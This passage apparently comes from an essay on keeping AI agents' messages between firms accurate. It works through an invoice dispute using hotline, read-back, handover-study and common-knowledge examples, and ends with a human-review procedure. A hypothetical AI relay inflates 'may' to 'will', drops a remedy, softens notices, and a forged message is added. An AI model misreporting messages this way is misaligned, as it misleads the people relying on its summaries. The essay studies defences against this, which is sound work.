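The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were in the air, so that Moscow would not think America was joining the war. The models in Payne's war games never produced an explanation of this kind.

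A direct channel conveys real threats as accurately as reassurances. Two days after Johnson's message, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance.

Companies can easily set up such a line, but bargaining on it could undermine a confidential mediator. They can reduce that risk by using the line only to ask whether the other side sent a message and what it meant. The buyer can answer both questions without revealing how weak its case is.

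### Read-back in cockpits and hospitals

On every flight, pilots read back the important parts of a controller's instructions, and the controller listens for mistakes. Kim Cardosi, who analysed recordings of these exchanges for American aviation authorities in the 1990s, found that pilots read back fewer than one instruction in a hundred incorrectly. Controllers failed to correct a sizeable share of those mistakes, so the method depends on someone listening carefully to the read-back.

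It also depends on both sides meaning the same thing. On 27 March 1977, a KLM jumbo jet was waiting on a foggy runway in Tenerife. The controller told it what route to fly after take-off but did not give it permission to leave. The co-pilot read the route back and added, "We are now at take-off." The controller, who seems to have thought the aircraft was waiting in position, said "OK" and told it to stand by, but a radio call from a Pan Am jet still on the runway garbled everything after "OK". The KLM captain had already begun his take-off, and 583 people died in the collision.

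In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (2004), Joan Barenfanger and colleagues had hospital laboratory staff ask the people they telephoned to repeat the results. The staff caught 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%) and could correct them immediately.

In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues studied a fuller method called I-PASS at nine children's hospitals. The doctor going off duty reports how ill each patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and says what might go wrong. The doctor taking over then restates the main points. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions after the programme began, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

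The programme also included training, written handover documents and observation by senior staff, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from read-back. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the programme, with no control group. A later study of 32 hospitals, published in 2023, found a 47% fall in harmful events attributed to handovers, but it relied on clinicians' own reports. In a randomised trial of a similar method in eight intensive care units, published in 2018, fewer clinicians said that a poor handover had left them unprepared, but patients did not leave intensive care any sooner.

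The recipient of a relayed message should restate the meaning in its own words. If the supplier only repeats the buyer's sentence, the buyer cannot tell how the supplier understood it. A restatement such as "You have decided to pause orders on Friday, and only a corrected invoice will stop you" would show the buyer both mistakes at once.

This reply should not go back through the same relay. A relay that turned "may" into "will" on the way out could turn "have decided to" into "are considering" on the way back. The buyer would then confirm something the supplier never wrote, and both would be more confident than before.

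### Why another confirmation is never quite enough

Suppose the dispute has gone badly and the two firms now want to make peace. They plan to resume payments and deliveries at the same time, because a firm that resumes alone loses more than it would gain if both resumed. The buyer proposes Monday, but its message may get lost, so it waits for a confirmation. The supplier confirms but does not know whether its confirmation arrived. The buyer can confirm that it did, but then the buyer does not know whether its own message arrived.

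In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that no finite exchange of messages solves this. Suppose some plan works, and take the version that needs the fewest messages to arrive. Whoever sends the last message will resume without knowing whether it got through. The recipient must therefore resume even if the message is lost, because otherwise the sender would resume alone. The plan would then work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed as few as possible.

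To coordinate with certainty, the firms need common knowledge of the plan, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. No finite number of confirmations is enough, because each adds only one level.

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Ariel Rubinstein (1989) showed that even a tiny risk of a message getting lost can prevent agreement. In a version with the two firms, the buyer's bank probably hasn't released the money the buyer needs, and only the buyer knows whether it has. If it has, the buyer's computer sends a message to the supplier's, and the computers automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost, which has a 1% chance of happening to each message.

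A supplier that hears nothing will not resume, because the bank has probably not released the money. If a buyer's first message goes unanswered, either the message was lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which had a 0.99% chance. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case the supplier will not resume. If resuming together is worth $10,000 to each firm and resuming alone costs $15,000, the buyer should expect to lose at least $2,560 by resuming, so it waits. A supplier whose last message has gone unanswered can reason in the same way, so the firms stay deadlocked however many messages get through.

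Rubinstein doubted that real people would still hold back after, say, seventeen messages. The argument also depends on a large loss for whoever moves alone. If moving alone cost only $5,000, the same gamble could earn the buyer about $2,460. Firms can therefore do more by reducing the loss from moving first than by adding confirmations. The buyer could pay into an account that a third party releases on delivery, or the firms could resume with one small shipment. A telephone call between the firms also comes close to creating common knowledge, since each hears the other agree.

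Most of the errors in the invoice dispute don't require common knowledge to fix. The supplier only needs to know whether the buyer has stopped paying, and one read-back is usually enough for that.

### A pause before the lorry turns round

A pause gives the other safeguards time to work. Ao and colleagues show that a system should send a decision to a person whenever acting automatically has a higher expected loss than human review, counting the delay and the reviewer's mistakes as part of the loss from review. They argue against triggers such as a fixed number of steps or mere disagreement between agents.

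Suppose, as before, that wrongly freezing a customer's credit costs $20,000 and that holding the freeze for half a day costs $300 on average. If the reviewer spots 80% of false messages, the check pays for itself when more than about 1.9% of such messages are false. If the reviewer spots only 20%, that threshold rises to 7.5%.

Reviewers can easily become that unreliable. Reid and colleagues warn that people who approve one request after another start approving by reflex, and that agents can produce requests faster than anyone can read them. They suggest limiting each reviewer's workload, letting low-risk and reversible actions through automatically, and adding known errors to the queue to see whether anyone notices. Reviewers also need to see the original message, because a manager who approves a credit freeze from the relay's summary alone has no more information than the agent that proposed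 it.

A firm should delay only the steps that do harm. If every message had to wait for approval, an apology or an offer to resume deliveries would arrive late too.

### Invoice 114, relayed with care

A company can impose all these measures on its own agents, but the buyer and the supplier have to agree on them. The earlier report by Reid and colleagues covered only agents controlled by one organisation and excluded remedies. Their 2026 report also covers agents from different organisations and sets out who can apply each control, although it makes no policy recommendations. For firms that deal with each other under shared rules, it suggests agreed definitions of key terms, a common message format, cancellation periods for large commitments and a procedure for disputes. It also suggests checking authority again at each sensitive step. These precautions are sensible, but Reid and colleagues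 did not test them on a dispute.

Suppose the two firms sign such an agreement before the trouble over invoice 114. It names a contact at each firm and defines "pause", "withhold" and "cancel". It also requires a human check for reassigning a production slot, freezing credit, recalling a delivery or cancelling a contract.

1. On Monday, the buyer's agent writes, "We may have to pause orders on Friday unless invoice 114 is corrected; a credit note would do." It also fills in a short form: possible consequence, pause orders; status, not decided; date, Friday; acceptable remedy, credit note. The buyer's software signs the note and the form together.
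2. The relay writes a summary in a separate field and makes a mistake: "The buyer will pause orders on Friday." Ordinary software attaches the signed original.
3. A program at the supplier checks the signature and looks for blank fields. Because the form names a consequence and a date, it also alerts a member of staff.
4. The supplier's scheduling agent proposes to give Friday's production slot to another customer. That step is on the list, so the program holds it and shows a manager the original beside the summary. She notices "may" and the offer to accept a credit note.
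5. She writes directly to the buyer's contact: "We understand that you have not decided to pause orders and that a credit note would settle this. We need a week to approve one. Can you wait?" The buyer agrees, and the slot stays where it is.

The same procedure handles the other faulty messages. If the relay leaves out the offer of a credit note, the buyer's form still contains it. If the forged sentence about withheld payments appears, it lacks the buyer's signature, so the manager phones the contact while the lorry keeps driving. The agreement should specify what happens if nobody answers. After four hours, for example, the supplier might hold back the next shipment without recalling the current one.

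A softened final notice is harder to catch, because it gives nobody a reason to propose a drastic step, so nothing triggers the pause. The alert in the third step addresses this as long as the buyer itself has entered the consequence and the date, because a relay that filled in the form could soften those too.

If 30 of the firms' 1,000 monthly messages set off an alert and each alert takes ten minutes to handle, the procedure uses five hours of staff time a month. If the buyer really has stopped paying, letting the lorry keep driving during the wait also means delivering parts that the supplier may never be paid for.
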